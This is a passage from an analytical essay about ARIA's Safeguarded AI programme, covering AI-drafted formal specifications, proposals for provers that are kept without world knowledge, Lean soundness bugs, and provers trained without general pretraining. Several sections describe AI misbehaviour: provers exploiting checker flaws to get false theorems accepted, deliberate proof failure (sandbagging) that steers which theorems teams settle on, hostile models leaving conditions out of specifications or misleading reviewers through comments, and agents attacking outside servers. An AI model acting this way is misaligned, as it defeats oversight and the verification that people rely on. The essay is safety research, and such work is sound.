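Other Creators are further from using language models this way. The Topos Institute, whose UK branch gets much of its funding from ARIA, is developing CatColab and demonstrated it at a programme meeting in 2025. *CatColab 0.2* (Carlson, 2025) describes it as software for making models of the world together. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), one of Topos's theory projects for ARIA plans for stakeholders, experts and "computer aides" to design an auditable model jointly. These aides could include language models, but CatColab is mainly meant to help people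 build models with each other.

The programme also includes a team at the University of Michigan that is building an environment based on type theory, the logic behind proof assistants such as Lean. Hazel, a programming environment from the same university, suggests how such a tool can guide a language model. When part of a program is missing, Hazel inserts a hole and works out the type of code that belongs there. *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (2024) describes an assistant that sends this information to GPT-4, along with relevant definitions from elsewhere in the program, and uses Hazel's error reports to correct the reply.

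In one example, the missing function takes the current state of a paint program and a user's action, and returns the new state. GPT-4 can't write it without the definitions of a state and an action, so Hazel supplies them. Type checking can rule out code of the wrong type, but it would accept a function that ignored the action and returned the old state. A modelling environment built this way would help a language model write well-formed specifications, but people would still have to check that they were the intended ones.

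Another project, alifib, lets AI agents build proofs in an experimental proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. Its kernel checks every step, so users need to trust the agents no more than they would a person. The agents help with proving, but who writes the definitions remains open.

In Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio, a neural network would learn to generate many possible theories of how the world works, each about as often as the evidence makes it probable. A safety check could then take account of every plausible theory instead of relying on one. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach to world models at level 2, or level 4 if the models pass further checks. In principle the network could learn from measurements alone, but they also want people to be able to inspect its theories, for example by translating them into ordinary language. When Bengio launched LawZero,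 a non-profit for building Scientist AI, in June 2025, he said it would start from open-source models. Such models have almost always had general pretraining, so LawZero's first systems would depend on pretraining too.

### Whether people should write the statements

Safeguarded AI has moved towards having AI help draft specifications and world models. In November 2025, Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* described a plan in which people would precisely specify a system, an AI would design it, and software would verify the design. Six months later, in the programme's new thesis, Ammann called for tools to help people and AI develop world models and specifications together, moving back and forth between informal ideas and formal statements.

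The best reason for people to write the statements themselves is that writing forces them to make decisions. An administrator who has to define revocation will have to ask what happens to offline devices. If the same administrator only reviews a finished draft, each line may look reasonable and the question may never come up. Reviewers tend to judge the conditions in the draft, but the most dangerous errors in this section's examples were missing conditions. The risk is greater if the model drafting the statements might be hostile, since it could choose which conditions to leave out.

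Some of what ARIA wants to verify, however, depends on the behaviour of processors, which manufacturers usually describe in prose documents hundreds of pages long. Few teams could formalise all of that by hand in the six weeks each sprint allows for building and proving. If they refused AI drafts, they would probably prove only a few narrow properties, which is level 3 in the ranking. An audited draft that covered more of the system could leave the system safer, even if the draft contained some mistakes.

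People also make mistakes when they write or review specifications, as the experts' grades and CLEVER's official specifications show. AI agents found the faults in CLEVER, which is a good reason to have models review specifications, whoever wrote them. A project that uses a model only as a critic also needs to trust it less, provided that people don't become less careful as a result.

The two views can be combined because a proof checker can verify that one formal statement follows from another. People could write a short statement of what matters most, such as that a laptop can't open a connection more than ten minutes after its access is revoked. A model would draft the detailed specification of the control plane, a prover would show that the short statement follows from it, and the kernel would check that proof. Auditors would have to read the short statement closely, along with assumptions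 such as the accuracy of the devices' clocks, but an error in the detailed draft could no longer make the short statement false.

This protects only the properties that someone thought to write down. For the rest of the detailed specification, the team still depends on tests, reviewers and the red team. But this approach uses human effort better than asking people to write everything or approve a long draft line by line, and it works with whatever model the team has.

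People should make some choices themselves, even if a language model could make them well. Whether a ten-minute delay is acceptable, or which region gets scarce vaccine first, depends on whose interests count and how much risk those people are willing to accept. A model can explain the options and work out their consequences, but it has no authority to choose between them. Ammann's thesis includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks, and on how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

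## The argument for withholding world knowledge from the prover

If people decide what to prove and a kernel checks the proof, the AI that searches for the proof needs very little information. To prove that a revoked laptop can't open a connection after ten minutes, a prover needs the definitions and the theorem, but nothing about laptops, thieves or the people who run the network. Several writers on AI safety have therefore proposed provers without such information, so that even a very capable one would be badly equipped to do harm.

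### The proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at a prover of this kind through a dialogue. Alice suggests an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it could still influence the world through its answers, so Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, withholds information about people and the hardware, and limits each answer to a few bits. Eventually the AI outputs only proofs, from the standard axioms of set theory, of theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1, after which thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but complains that it is now useless.

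The safety of that design comes mainly from its narrow output. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* gives reasons for restricting the information itself, for AI systems in general. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people test the design on made-up data before they trust it. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good to the testers is probably good, but if it has one, the design may look good only because it suits what testers tend to approve. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to students who study past tests, which makes their scores a worse guide to how well they know the subject.

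They also argue that information about people makes faults more dangerous. A system with a good model of human psychology can more easily work out which loopholes its operators will overlook. And if a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the system's objective, the mistake would be less dangerous if the objective concerned abstract puzzles rather than human preferences.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) builds on this argument with a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to make sure its reasoning involved nothing else.

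*Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, a forum post, describes something closer to a pure prover. A mathematician would type in definitions, each built from earlier ones down to the axioms of set theory, but no proofs. Developers would generate random well-formed statements from these definitions and train the model by having it try to prove or disprove them. The sketch in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is less strict, since the training data would include computer science.

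### The premises

The proposals differ in detail, but the argument for a knowledge-restricted prover needs four premises:

1. An AI system can't plan serious harm without information about people, computers and institutions.
2. Formal mathematics neither contains this information nor implies it.
3. A prover without this information can still be strong.
4. Proofs are what safety requires from advanced AI.

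If all four are true, people can get what they need from a system that couldn't plan to hurt them. It will take experiments to find out whether such a prover can be strong, though the top models on ProofBench all had general pretraining.

There is also a worry that a strong enough prover would defeat the purpose of withholding world knowledge. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* includes a remark that good theorem proving is "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work. But even a brilliant reasoner can't work out the name of a country from the axioms of set theory. If the remark is right, a restricted prover could still lack the facts it would need to do harm, but it could infer much more from any facts that leaked in. Developers would then have to guard more strictly against leaks as the prover improved.

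### Whether harm takes knowledge of the world

Tegmark and Omohundro hold that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Taking such actions deliberately requires information. For example, a system with no data on engineers, language or access can't persuade an engineer to grant it access.

A prover with no information about anything outside the logic can still cause harm by accident. If it is rewarded for accepted proofs, it may stumble on a flaw in the checker and learn to use it to get false theorems accepted. A false theorem about an infusion pump puts the patient in as much danger as if the prover had planned the deception.

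A prover can also pick up information after training. If it can run programs on its host computer, it can learn from file names, error messages and how long operations take. Developers would have to restrict what the prover can observe while it works as well as what it trains on. A prover that only submits proofs and learns whether the kernel accepted them gets very little information.

Hubinger is cautious about how much safety the restriction provides. He expects that, in the limit, the most capable STEM AIs would have goals that conflict with people's, because acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. Keeping the model's attention on mathematics isn't quite enough, since it could create another model that does consider the outside world. He therefore wants another safeguard, such as preventing the model from developing any internal process that pursues goals,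 or ensuring that any such process is short-sighted. He thinks these safeguards would be easier to enforce in a model without information about people, partly because modelling agents makes a system more likely to become one.

The worry about creating other models applies mainly to systems whose output people run, and nobody needs to run a proof of a fixed theorem. But *Squeezing foundations research assistance* also has the prover search for short programs with interesting provable properties, including designs for AI. The post describes asking the prover questions as safe, but running the programs it finds with large amounts of computing power as "ABSOLUTELY NOT SAFE".

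### What formal mathematics gives away

The strongest part of the argument is the claim that mathematics doesn't imply facts about the world. A theorem of arithmetic would be true whether or not people existed, so a prover can't deduce from the axioms that people exist.

The choice of theorems in a library carries information about the world, because people formalise what interests them. A library full of results about differential equations is evidence that things in the world change continuously. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. Training on random statements would remove most of this information, leaving only what is in the choice of definitions.

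Human-written libraries also contain information in a much plainer form. Theorems have mathematicians' names, comments explain in English what a result is for, and files often list their authors. Developers can delete comments and rename everything automatically. After this treatment, the function that limits the infusion pump's dose would look like this:

```lean
def f (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if b ≤ a then b else a

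theorem t (a b : Nat) : f a b ≤ a := by
  unfold f
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl a
```

The proof is unchanged, and the file no longer contains any hint of a pump, a dose or a patient. Nobody has to trust the renaming software, because someone can restore the original names and have the kernel check the proof against the original theorem.

In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) tested how much models rely on names. He took 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from basic axioms, and scrambled the names to varying degrees, up to completely random characters. Five models attempted each theorem five times at each level of scrambling. All five took longer when the names were scrambled. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also significantly less accurate, while DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2,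 which all reason at length before answering, showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

This suggests that a strong prover can work on files without meaningful names, though it needs more computing time. The result is limited to elementary arithmetic, which a model might recognise from its structure whatever the names, although the models' output never mentioned this. The experiment supports removing meaningful names from the problems a prover works on, but it can't show whether a prover could learn its skills from files without them, because these models had learned to reason from ordinary text.

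### Software as the hard case

ARIA's cybersecurity teams want proofs about real systems, so the prover needs a precise description of each one. For the SSH server, this includes the code, the rules for each stage of a login and the ways the operating system can interrupt the program. Ammann's call also suggests a server for TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The theorem for that server has to cover an attacker who fully controls the network and may try to impersonate a server or push both sides into using weaker encryption.

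Renaming removes less world knowledge here than in mathematics. The SSH standards require computers to exchange readable text, such as "password" and "publickey" for two ways of logging in, and a theorem about the server's behaviour has to mention these strings. A team could avoid this by proving the theorem for any set of distinct strings and substituting the real ones afterwards. But the description would still show how one machine tries to force another into a forbidden state, so it would still teach the prover something about attacking computers.

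Proving and attacking are also closely related skills. When a program doesn't meet its specification, a good prover may be able to disprove the theorem by finding a sequence of messages that breaks the program. A criminal could therefore use a prover with no information about people to attack other people's software, by giving it formal descriptions of that software. Withholding knowledge protects against plans the prover might make by itself, but does very little to prevent users from misusing it.

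The difficulty grows as verification becomes more ambitious. Ammann wants to extend proofs from source code down to compiled programs, processors and eventually circuit designs, because attackers can exploit any unverified layer. But *Squeezing foundations research assistance* considers the prover safe to question partly because it lacks information about its own processor. ARIA's suggested targets also include a proof-checking kernel and a runtime that confines AI agents. A prover working on these would receive an exact description of software that might later check its proofs or confine it.

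Developers can manage some of this risk by fixing the prover's parameters after training and starting every job with a fresh copy, so that what it receives for one job doesn't carry over to the next. But the premise that the prover has no information about computers is false for much of the work that ARIA is paying for. The claim that it has little information about people and institutions is much more plausible.

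### Whether proofs are what safety requires

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice suggests that her prover would be useful because it could settle major mathematical questions. Bob replies that a lack of proofs rarely holds back his own field, AI alignment. He estimates that if alignment researchers had always had such a machine, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead but alignment would be ahead by only a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems too, Bob objects that it could then smuggle in something dangerous.

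The objection is much weaker against guaranteed safe AI. The theorem that an SSH server should satisfy is hard to write, but ARIA could sketch it in a paragraph. Until recently, proving it would have taken specialists years, and a machine that only proved fixed theorems would remove most of that work.

A prover without world knowledge wouldn't help with the rest of the guarantee. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that to use a solved problem like theorem proving to bring about a better future, someone has to turn useful tasks into precise ones that don't refer to people, and the only candidates are humans and systems that don't model humans. Hubinger adds that STEM AI can't help align later AI systems, because its safety depends on not considering people. He worries that it could make the world more vulnerable by advancing technology without advancing the understanding of alignment. A prover confined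 to verification seems less likely to do that than an AI built for science in general, but better mathematics could speed up AI development too.

### The reply from proof checking

The main reply to the proposal is that a proof checker already makes the prover's knowledge irrelevant. If the checker's kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts a proof only when the statement being proved follows from the axioms, then any statement with an accepted proof follows from the axioms, no matter who produced the proof or why.

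The guarantee covers every proof that any system could write, even a hostile system with complete knowledge of the world, but it doesn't cover the choice of S. It also depends on several assumptions, and restricting the prover's knowledge affects them very differently.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Effect of restricting the prover |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel is sound | It accepts a proof of a false theorem | Small |
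| The statement is the right one | An empty list satisfies a theorem about sorting | None, if someone else wrote the statement |
| The world model is faithful | A model of truck drivers omits a legal rest break | None |
| The prover affects nothing except through the checked proof | An agent attacks another computer during the search | Large |

Whatever knowledge the prover contains, people still have to ensure that the statement and the world model are correct. They must also establish that the proof is about the right system. Ammann's thesis gives the example of a regulator who receives a company's safety proof and needs good reason to believe that it applies to the company's actual product.

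The reply is weaker when the AI writes the program as well as the proof. The kernel then guarantees that the program has the stated property, but many programs may have it, and the AI chooses among them. A hostile model that understood how a hospital works could pick one that behaved badly in a situation the specification didn't mention. A restricted prover would lack the knowledge to make that choice. It could still write a bad program by accident, like the sorting function that returns an empty list, but testers are more likely to catch an accidental fault than a deliberate one. Restriction is therefore more useful for vericoding than for proofs about code that people have already written.

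A similar problem affects controllers. If a model optimises a controller for a flawed simulation, the controller may favour situations in which the simulation is too optimistic, so the errors will come up more often than random testing would suggest. This can happen even if the model has no information about the real world, so withholding world knowledge would prevent only deliberate exploitation of the errors.

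### The soundness of the proof stack

The Lean flaw of July 2026 shows how an unsound kernel can matter in practice. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a repository contained a false, AI-produced disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The repository passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. They describe the flaw as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's logic.

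In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three further soundness problems in the kernel, all found through adversarial testing with AI. The same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The flaw was in a function outside the kernel that cuts up text, and the company's researchers had found it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. People who rely on Lean's ordinary display of a checked proof therefore have to trust more than its small kernel.

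ARIA expects proof checkers to come under more pressure. In the cybersecurity call, Ammann writes that this is because AI-driven search "will relentlessly find any corner cases" in them. She singles out reinforcement learning as a cause.

This admission matters because it identifies a weakness in the reply from proof checking that exists whatever the prover's intentions. Jason Rute (2025) made a similar point in the Lean community's chat about a bug that a DeepSeek prover had exploited, suggesting that the model might have treated the faulty step as legitimate in its written reasoning. Looking for signs of hostility could not detect this kind of failure.

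Withholding world knowledge would help a little. A general model may have read Lean's source code and published reports of old flaws, while a restricted prover would have to find flaws by trial and error. But a prover without human text to imitate would probably need far more reinforcement learning, which would give it more chances to exploit flaws in the checker. It would also have no way to tell that a three-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is suspicious. General models' knowledge has been useful to defenders too, since these models have helped find several flaws that Lean's developers have since fixed.

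Running several kernels helps more, but only if their flaws are unrelated. If two kernels each accepted one in a thousand invalid proofs, and their failures were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But a search rewarded only when both kernels accept does not sample proofs at random, and would tend to find any invalid proofs that both accept.

A better remedy is to prove that the kernel is correct. Ammann's call cites Candle, a verified kernel for an older proof assistant called HOL Light. Candle's developers verified it down to the machine code. MetaCoq's developers have verified a checker for a large part of the logic of another proof assistant, Coq. Verifying a kernel for Lean's full logic that is fast enough for everyday use is still an open problem. Solving it would benefit every project that uses Lean, whichever model writes its proofs.

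The software around the kernel needs as much care as the kernel itself. In May 2025, Rute argued for a checker for AI-generated proofs and proofs submitted for prize money, and wanted people to treat its failures as seriously as kernel bugs. Later that year, in an exchange with Rute, Violeta Hernández distinguished tricks that make Lean accept a contradiction from valid proofs of the wrong theorem (Rute and Hernández 2025). Better checkers can eliminate the tricks, but they can't correct a wrong theorem in the trusted file.

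### What a prover does besides proving

The reply from proof checking assumes that the prover affects the world only through the proofs that the kernel accepts. This was true of Alice's computer on the Moon, but not of a coding agent with internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers while working on exercises, and no check of their final answers could have prevented the attack.

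Restricting an agent's knowledge helps most in keeping it off other companies' servers, because an agent that has never encountered networks, passwords or companies is much less likely to find its way there. But developers can get much of the same protection by confining the agent. ARIA suggests, as one target, a runtime that gives each agent explicit permissions for particular files, tools and network addresses, with a proof that it can't use anything else. Ammann's call is for ways to limit what an agent can do even if an attacker has taken it over, rather than ways to make it well behaved.

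Confinement works for any model, but it also depends on software, and a strong general model has more information to use in looking for a flaw. Both restricting the prover's knowledge and confining it would be safer than either precaution alone. This matters most for very long searches, in which millions of attempts run without anyone watching.

A proof can also affect the people who read it. In projects such as Signal Shot, people check that proofs are readable and easy to maintain, so a general model could use comments to mislead them. In Yudkowsky's design, people read only a single bit. Deleting comments before anyone sees the file would be a simple compromise, though it would make the proofs harder to maintain.

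Kumar and Garrabrant's point about independent audits applies less to proofs than to other outputs. A kernel checks a proof without regard to how convincing it looks, so modelling human judgement doesn't help a prover pass the check. But people approve specifications partly by judging whether they look right. The best argument for keeping information about people out of an AI system is therefore strongest when the system drafts specifications, which is also when it most needs that information.

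### How much depends on alignment

Ammann's thesis leaves open how much the programme can gain from AI, because that depends on the systems' alignment and reliability. ARIA is therefore monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". This is compatible with the call's claim that using AI to work faster doesn't require trusting it, because the call is about whether an accepted proof is valid, while the thesis's open question is how much useful work a team can get done.

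An unaligned prover could reduce that work by deliberately failing to find proofs. A kernel can reject a bad proof, but it can't detect that the prover could have found a good one. Kang and Kim's result implies that even an honest prover with a fixed budget will miss some provable statements, so failure alone is not suspicious.

A prover's failures can also influence which statement a team ends up with. Suppose a team asks for a proof that a revoked laptop can never connect more than ten minutes after revocation, and the model returns no proof. Short of time, the team tries a weaker theorem that covers only laptops that were online when they were revoked, and the model proves it. Every accepted proof is valid, but the choice of S depended partly on which proofs the prover returned. The reply from proof checking works only if people choose the statement and then keep it fixed.

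A prover without world knowledge would also fail, probably more often, but it would have no information about which failures would serve a purpose in the world. Teams that use general models can get some of this benefit if they give the same theorem to models from different companies and weaken a specification only when they have a reason unrelated to the proof.

### A general model for statements and a restricted one for proofs

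*AI that shouldn't work yet kind of does*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes splitting the work between two models. Developers would train "ZFCbot" only on formal mathematics, perhaps on random formulas, and then freeze its parameters. "ChatMathsGPT" would be like an ordinary language model but could send questions to ZFCbot during training. Training on mathematical papers would teach it to match informal claims with formal ones, and training on discussions of politics and economics would teach it to pick out the parts that mathematics can model. People would read the theorems that pass between the models but not the proofs, which would make the system much easier to oversee.

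The post's plan for producing new research on AI alignment is, by its own description, held together "by duct tape and hope". In guaranteed safe AI, the same design would serve a more modest purpose. The general model would draft a specification for the WireGuard control plane, people would audit it, and a program would replace the names. The restricted model would then search for a proof, and the kernel would check the proof against the original statement.

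One commenter on the post considers the language model by far the more dangerous half of the mixed design, because it has to model people and the future to choose questions for the prover. The kernel also can't check this half. The design therefore restricts the prover, which needed the least trust to begin with, while the language model can still propose a subtly inadequate specification. A project that adopted this design instead of auditing its specifications carefully would be less safe than one that used a single frontier model and audited them well.

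The design still has advantages over using one frontier model for everything. Proof search, which takes most of the computation and involves the longest unsupervised runs, would take place in a system with almost no information about the world. The general model could be weaker, since drafting a statement that people can audit doesn't require superhuman ability. Safeguarded AI's 2024 plan had a similar division, but its stronger system was also a frontier model. In the mixed design, the most capable component would have the least information, which is an improvement if such a prover can be made strong enough. However, a team would have to build and run two systems.

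The post considers two design choices that would undermine the restriction on the prover's knowledge. The first is to let the two models exchange the long lists of numbers that neural networks use internally, which would be more powerful but harder for people to interpret. The second is to train ZFCbot on whatever questions the language model asks, which the post notes would give data a route from one model to the other. It would be safer to pass only formal statements with the names removed, and to train the prover on material that the general model did not help select.

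This strict separation would be hard to maintain. When a prover gets stuck, the most useful help is often an intermediate lemma or a hint about strategy, and general models are good at supplying both. A lemma is a formal statement, so it can be passed to the prover in the same way as a theorem. But a hint in English is useful only to a prover that can read English, and such a prover has already learned a good deal about people.

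The general model would need safeguards of its own, and Bengio's Scientist AI suggests one approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies three properties of an agent: intelligence (which includes acquiring and using knowledge), the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence, including its knowledge, and minimise the other two. It would have no freedom in choosing its output, which would always be its best estimate of a probability. Such a system couldn't draft a specification in the usual way, but it could estimate how likely a draft was to permit something its authors would reject. If it worked, it would use broad knowledge of the world to critique specifications, which a restricted prover can't do.

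## How well provers do without general pretraining

Relying on a restricted prover to write the proofs makes sense only if it can find them. The strongest provers of 2026 all build on models pretrained on general text. But researchers have also trained provers on axioms alone, on machine-generated proofs, or on mathematics and code, and some of these provers were the best of their time.

### Axioms alone

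Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo, their agent that learns from axioms alone, on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. One network writes conjectures, suggests proof steps and estimates which goals are provable. In each of five rounds, the agent wrote 200 conjectures, searched for a proof of each, and trained on what it found.

For this to work, the conjectures have to be difficult but still within reach. Minimo rates a proved statement by the probability that its own network would have produced the proof. A four-step proof has probability 1/16 if the network would have chosen each step with probability 1/2. Minimo labels the least probable tenth of its proofs "hard" and the most probable half "trivial", then prompts the network to generate more hard statements. As the network improves, old proofs become more probable, so a statement has to be more difficult to count as hard.

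At first, Minimo proves only 10 to 20 per cent of its conjectures. In arithmetic it often proposes false statements such as 2 + 1 = 0, but while searching for a proof it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then trains as if that had been the goal. When Poesia and colleagues switched this feature off, the agent settled on easy conjectures in all three subjects and stopped progressing.

With the feature on, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. The agent also got better at proving human-written theorems that it never saw in training. These were 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game. Only the agent's final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers, which requires induction on the right variable.

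Minimo stalled because it can't build on its own results and must start every proof from the axioms. A proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. Minimo therefore made its conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. In group theory, the last round's conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity element, and multiplying by it changes nothing, so the statement is long but almost trivial. A larger library would also make Minimo's proof environment too slow, because the environment lists every possible next step.

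Two years later, *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) described an agent that does keep lemmas. It works in propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". Even "A implies A" takes five steps to prove in this system, and the agent searches at most seven steps ahead, so it needs lemmas to get far. After each round of training, it selects general theorems that it has trouble proving again and makes each available as a single step. Over six rounds it found tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38 as lemmas.

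The agent's discoveries included 9 of 30 problems from Kleene's textbook. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 7, but it had one attempt at each problem, while the agent took over eight million search steps in total. Ota and colleagues don't claim that their method is better than language models in general. GPT-5 solved more of the problems when it received the agent's lemmas. For example, it failed to prove that A implies "not-A implies B" on its own, but succeeded when given two of the lemmas. A prover without any human text can therefore find lemmas that are useful to a general model, at least in a system this small.

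It's unclear how far provers can get without general pretraining. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network, with links between those of similar meaning. They prove that if the network is well connected, an agent that wanders through it proposing and proving statements can increase its stock of proved theorems exponentially. But they note that in practice such agents tend to drift towards artificially complicated statements, as Minimo did, and they propose rewarding diversity to counter this. The theorems are useful to a verification project only if they include lemmas about programs, and nobody has yet trained a prover from axioms alone to verify anything like an SSH server.

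### Synthetic proofs and a hand-built engine

The best example of a prover learning a difficult subject without human proofs comes from geometry. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An average gold medallist would solve about 26.

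AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a hand-built deduction engine. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it has derived everything it can from a diagram. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. If the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests adding a point, such as the midpoint of the third side, and the engine tries again. Choosing a point is the creative part, because there are infinitely many options.

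The engine also produced the training data. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and had the engine derive what followed from each. For every derived fact, a program traced back which conditions and steps were necessary. When a proof used a point that the statement didn't mention, the program moved that point from the problem into the solution, so a model trained on the example would learn to add it. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved added points. The model started from random parameters and trained only on this data.

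Much of the system's strength comes from the engine:

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with AlphaGeometry's own model | 25 |

On a broader set of 231 problems, the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2 per cent and AlphaGeometry solved 98.7 per cent. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) narrowed the gap on the olympiad problems without a neural network. They combined the deduction engine with Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that turns geometry into polynomial equations, and solved 21 of the 30 problems, 4 fewer than AlphaGeometry.

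The table also shows that in early 2024 a specialised model helped the engine far more than a general one did. GPT-4 added one solved problem to the engine's total, while a model trained only on synthetic geometry added 11.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare direct test of pretraining. Two models of about 3 billion parameters were trained on the same synthetic geometry, one starting from random parameters and the other from a Gemini model already trained on public mathematical datasets. The pretrained model made better predictions at first, but after 200 billion tokens the two were equally good, and they performed about equally on olympiad problems. They suggested slightly different points to add to the diagrams, so the full system used both. It solved 42 of 50 problems, and its improved symbolic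 engine could solve 16 of those without a language model.

This is good evidence that earlier training stops mattering when a subject offers practically unlimited examples. The pretrained model had specialised in mathematics, though, so this doesn't test the effect of pretraining on general text. Most subjects also lack an engine that can generate hundreds of millions of proofs, some harder than olympiad problems.

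General models have since caught up in geometry too. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language-model agent that solved 44 of the same 50 problems. It needed only 13,000 training examples, 0.004 per cent of AlphaGeometry2's total. InternGeometry still relies on a deduction engine, but using a general model seems to have removed the need for nearly all of the synthetic data.

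### Mathematics and code

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020), from OpenAI, reports an experiment that is still among the most direct comparisons of different kinds of pretraining for proofs. Polu and Sutskever built a prover called GPT-f for Metamath. They pretrained networks of two sizes in different ways, trained them on about 38,000 proofs from Metamath's main library, and measured how many of about 1,000 other theorems each could prove.

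| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| General web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| General web text, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| General web text, then code and mathematics | 34.8% | 42.6% |

In the larger network, pretraining on general web text raised the score by 8 points, and adding a mixture of code and mathematics raised it by another 3. The mixture had only 16 billion tokens, compared with 260 billion for the web text, so it raised the score more per token. Polu and Sutskever suggest that pretraining gives the network features useful for formal reasoning. They think some of these features go beyond syntax, because the mixture with mathematics did better than code alone.

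The experiment didn't include a network pretrained only on mathematics and code, so its results are weaker evidence that provers need general text than they are often taken to be. Both networks trained on code had been trained on web text first. The networks without pretraining also had much less training overall, so some of the 8 points may come from the amount of text, or from the mathematics that any large sample of the web contains.

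Pretraining also helped the larger network more, adding 11 points compared with 6 for the smaller one. A prover without pretraining would fall further behind as models grew if this pattern held, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 700 million.

The amount of formal data may explain why the GPT-f and AlphaGeometry2 experiments seem to conflict. GPT-f had about a billion tokens of Metamath, which the networks without pretraining trained on about 18 times over. AlphaGeometry2's models could train on hundreds of billions of tokens of synthetic geometry. Pretraining probably matters most when formal examples are scarce. A project that wants a restricted prover therefore needs a large source of formal problems that doesn't depend on human proofs.

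AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, uses a network with 3 billion parameters. Hubert and colleagues pretrained the network on code and mathematical text instead of the general web, going over the same 300 billion tokens about 50 times. They then trained it on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It gained most of its skill in the next stage, when it tried to prove or disprove millions of problems that a Gemini-based model had translated into Lean.

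During this stage, a program favoured problems at the edge of AlphaProof's ability over those AlphaProof always or never solved. For each problem, AlphaProof searched a tree of possible proof steps. Its network suggested steps and estimated how many more each branch would need, and Lean rejected invalid steps. Every proof or disproof then became training data. The translations didn't have to be accurate, and often weren't. Even the final version of the translator was right only 60 per cent of the time on 50 representative olympiad problems.

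For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained while it was trying to solve them. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof practised on these until it could prove the original. At the 2024 olympiad it spent two to three days on each of the three problems it solved. With AlphaGeometry2's solution to the geometry problem, the combined system scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

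AlphaProof is the closest large-scale system so far to the prover that Dalrymple and colleagues sketched, which would train only on mathematics and computer science. It isn't fully knowledge-restricted, because its pretraining text included ordinary language and it needed a general model to translate its training problems and write the variants.

The variants' contribution is easier to estimate. Without them, AlphaProof solved 39.4 per cent of a set of problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, using 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With the variants and much more computing power, it solved 56.1 per cent. The trained prover was therefore strong without further help from Gemini, though nobody has tested how well it would have done if its training problems had come from another source.

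A much smaller project, *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), followed in October 2026. It trained a prover of the same general design from scratch and published all of its data and software. The prover started with 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, learned proof steps from Mathlib, then practised on about 97,000 machine-translated problems. It solved 50.8 per cent of the test problems in MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in Lean. HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system of this kind, had solved 41 per cent with about 90 times as much computing power.

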